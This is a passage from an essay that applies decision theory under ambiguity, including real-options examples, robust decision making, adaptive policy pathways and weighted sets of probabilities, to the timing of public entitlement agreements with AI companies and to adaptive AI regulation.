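Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 2007, consider a firm with a patent that can build a factory now or wait a year. Suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 30 this year. Next year, the patent's last, it will earn 180 in a boom or 60 in a slump. A firm that waits will build only if there is a boom. Ignoring interest, their formulas give these values:

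| What the firm knows about next year | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds of a boom | 50 | 40 |
| Even odds, with profits of 210 or 30 instead | 50 | 55 |
| Chance of a boom anywhere from 20% to 80% | 14 | 16 |

The firm in the bottom row judges each choice by the least favorable probability. Greater risk and ambiguity both lead it to wait. Risk makes waiting more valuable and leaves the value of building unchanged. Ambiguity lowers the value of both choices, but it lowers the value of building more because a firm that waits can avoid the slump.

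Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, show that ambiguity can also lead an investor to act sooner. In their example, an investor can pay 145 for a project now worth 150. In the next period its value will rise or fall by half, and a payoff then counts only a fifth as much as one today. Investing now yields a profit of 5. Investing after a rise would yield 80, so with even odds, waiting is worth 80 × ½ × ⅕ = 8. If the chance of a rise might be as low as a quarter, the investor values waiting at only 4 and invests immediately.

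The two cases differ in what the decision maker is unsure about. Miao and Wang's investor knows what the project is worth today and is unsure only about what waiting will bring, while the patent holder is unsure what the factory will earn once it is built. Miao and Wang prove that ambiguity about waiting hastens action. Ambiguity about only the final payoff delays it, and when both are ambiguous, either effect can be stronger. They mention earlier work with a similar result, in which job seekers who distrust the odds of a better offer accept a job sooner.

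People deciding on entitlements have both kinds of doubt. They are unsure about *h*, which affects what happens if they wait, and this is a reason to sign. They are also unsure which design is right and whether the stronger side will honour it, which affects what they get after signing.

Suppose people are certain to learn which design is right if the window stays open. If they have even odds of choosing correctly now, signing is worth 70, and they should wait only if the highest *h* they consider plausible is below 1/3. If their chance of choosing correctly could be as low as 1/4, signing could be worth only 40 + 60 × 1/4 = 55, and they should wait only if the highest plausible *h* is below 1/2. But if *h* could also be as high as 60%, waiting could be worth only 46, and they should sign.

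Uncertainty about how to design the entitlements is a reason to wait only if time will resolve it, and distrust of the stronger side is a reason to wait only if promises made later will be more reliable.

### Plans that change with events

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making* for problems where people can't agree on forecasts. Analysts simulate each proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues added *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a way to plan over time. Planners work out several sequences of measures, estimate the conditions in which each measure would stop working, and choose warning signs that tell them when to switch.

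An adaptive plan for entitlements might start with a guaranteed minimum funded from general taxes. If a few AI companies were earning very large profits by 2030, the government would begin buying their shares. If competition had instead driven prices down to costs, the government would raise the share of tax revenue that goes to the public. People would not have to predict today which of these will happen.

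Dutch planners who use this method for flood defences need only their own government's permission to raise a dike later. But people who lose leverage can't count on being able to take the later steps in their plan. They would need to write those steps into law early or make them automatic, and to act at once on any sign that they are losing the power to change course.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies some of these ideas to AI policy. It argues that AI companies' safety policies have triggers for internal events, such as a model reaching a dangerous capability, but few for events in the wider world. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and governments file "if-then" plans before a crisis. Each plan would name a threshold, the action it triggers and the resources behind that action. Companies might also post bonds that they forfeit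 if they fail to act. A similar registry could record what an AI company would pay if automation displaced a certain share of workers. Mengesha admits that companies gain bargaining power from staying vague, which makes them unlikely to volunteer.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) uses a worst-case rule to design limits on risky technologies. In its model, a developer learns privately whether a technology is safe, and a regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. The regulator gets the best worst-case outcome by charging a fixed fee, leaving development untaxed up to a hard limit, and stopping it there. The limit protects against a developer who grows a little more confident each month without a disaster, enough to continue when the regulator would stop if it knew the same facts. If the regulator is also learning, it should move the limit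 as its beliefs change.

A government could use the same structure to protect leverage, though Koh and Sanguanmoo don't discuss entitlements. It might approve data centres freely up to a fixed total and refuse any more until companies sign an agreement. It could raise the total if its own statistics, not the companies' assurances, showed that companies still depended heavily on workers. The limit would work only while the government could enforce it, and companies might build abroad.

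Policy analysts have also recommended adaptive approaches more generally. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends regular review and revision as the default for new technologies, with separate planning for extreme outcomes. It also warns that companies may evade rules. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prioritise measures that avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and keep later options open. This resembles the reasoning behind a guaranteed minimum, though the paper is about national strategy.

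Even when a policy is tested in thousands of futures, someone has to decide which ones to include. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that some important events involving advanced AI may be ones nobody has yet imagined, and a computer can't test a policy against a mechanism its programmers left out. In a discussion under *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, one participant accepts that a list of worst cases can be arbitrary but replies that researchers have methods for finding relevant scenarios. That is fair, and a large set of futures is harder to rig than a list of three, but it still depends on what somebody thought to vary.

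### The case for rough probabilities

Savage lost faith in minimax rules, and in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) he counted them among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. He argued that careful study of which decision rules are defensible leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities, the odds at which someone would be willing to act.

On this view, people who decline to estimate *h* still act on an implicit estimate. If learning is certain, anyone who waits instead of signing a full design is acting as though *h* were below 1/3. They may as well ask themselves whether they believe it is. They don't need to decide between 12% and 27%, since both are below the threshold.

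Sometimes one choice is best across a wide range of estimates. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes a choice that is better under every plausible probability from one that only has a better worst case. If people are certain to learn the answer, the guaranteed minimum is the best of the three main choices for any *h* between 12.5% and 50%. Two advisers who estimate *h* at 15% and 45% could therefore both recommend it without resolving their disagreement. If people have only an even chance of learning the answer, the upper limit falls to 29%, and the adviser who says 45% would want a full design.

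*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much risk of human extinction would be acceptable in exchange for faster growth from AI, and finds the answer "extremely sensitive" to how much people dislike risk. Two governments that agreed on every probability could therefore still reach opposite decisions if one disliked risk more than the other.

People can also keep several probability estimates and trust some more than others. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, note that someone who updates each estimate in a set separately may fail to learn properly from new evidence. They therefore give each estimate a weight, which falls if events make that estimate look wrong. People then multiply each option's expected regret under each estimate by that estimate's weight, and choose the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

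Suppose the two advisers meant that the window has a 5% or 60% chance of closing each year, and three years later it is still open. The lower estimate gave this about an 86% chance and the higher one 6%, so the higher estimate should now get about a thirteenth of the lower one's weight. If the payoffs haven't changed, the largest weighted regret from waiting another year falls from 24 to less than 2, compared with 3 for signing the minimum. People who would have signed the minimum at the start should therefore now wait. But they would have to be sure the window was still open, and they might find that out only by trying to sign.
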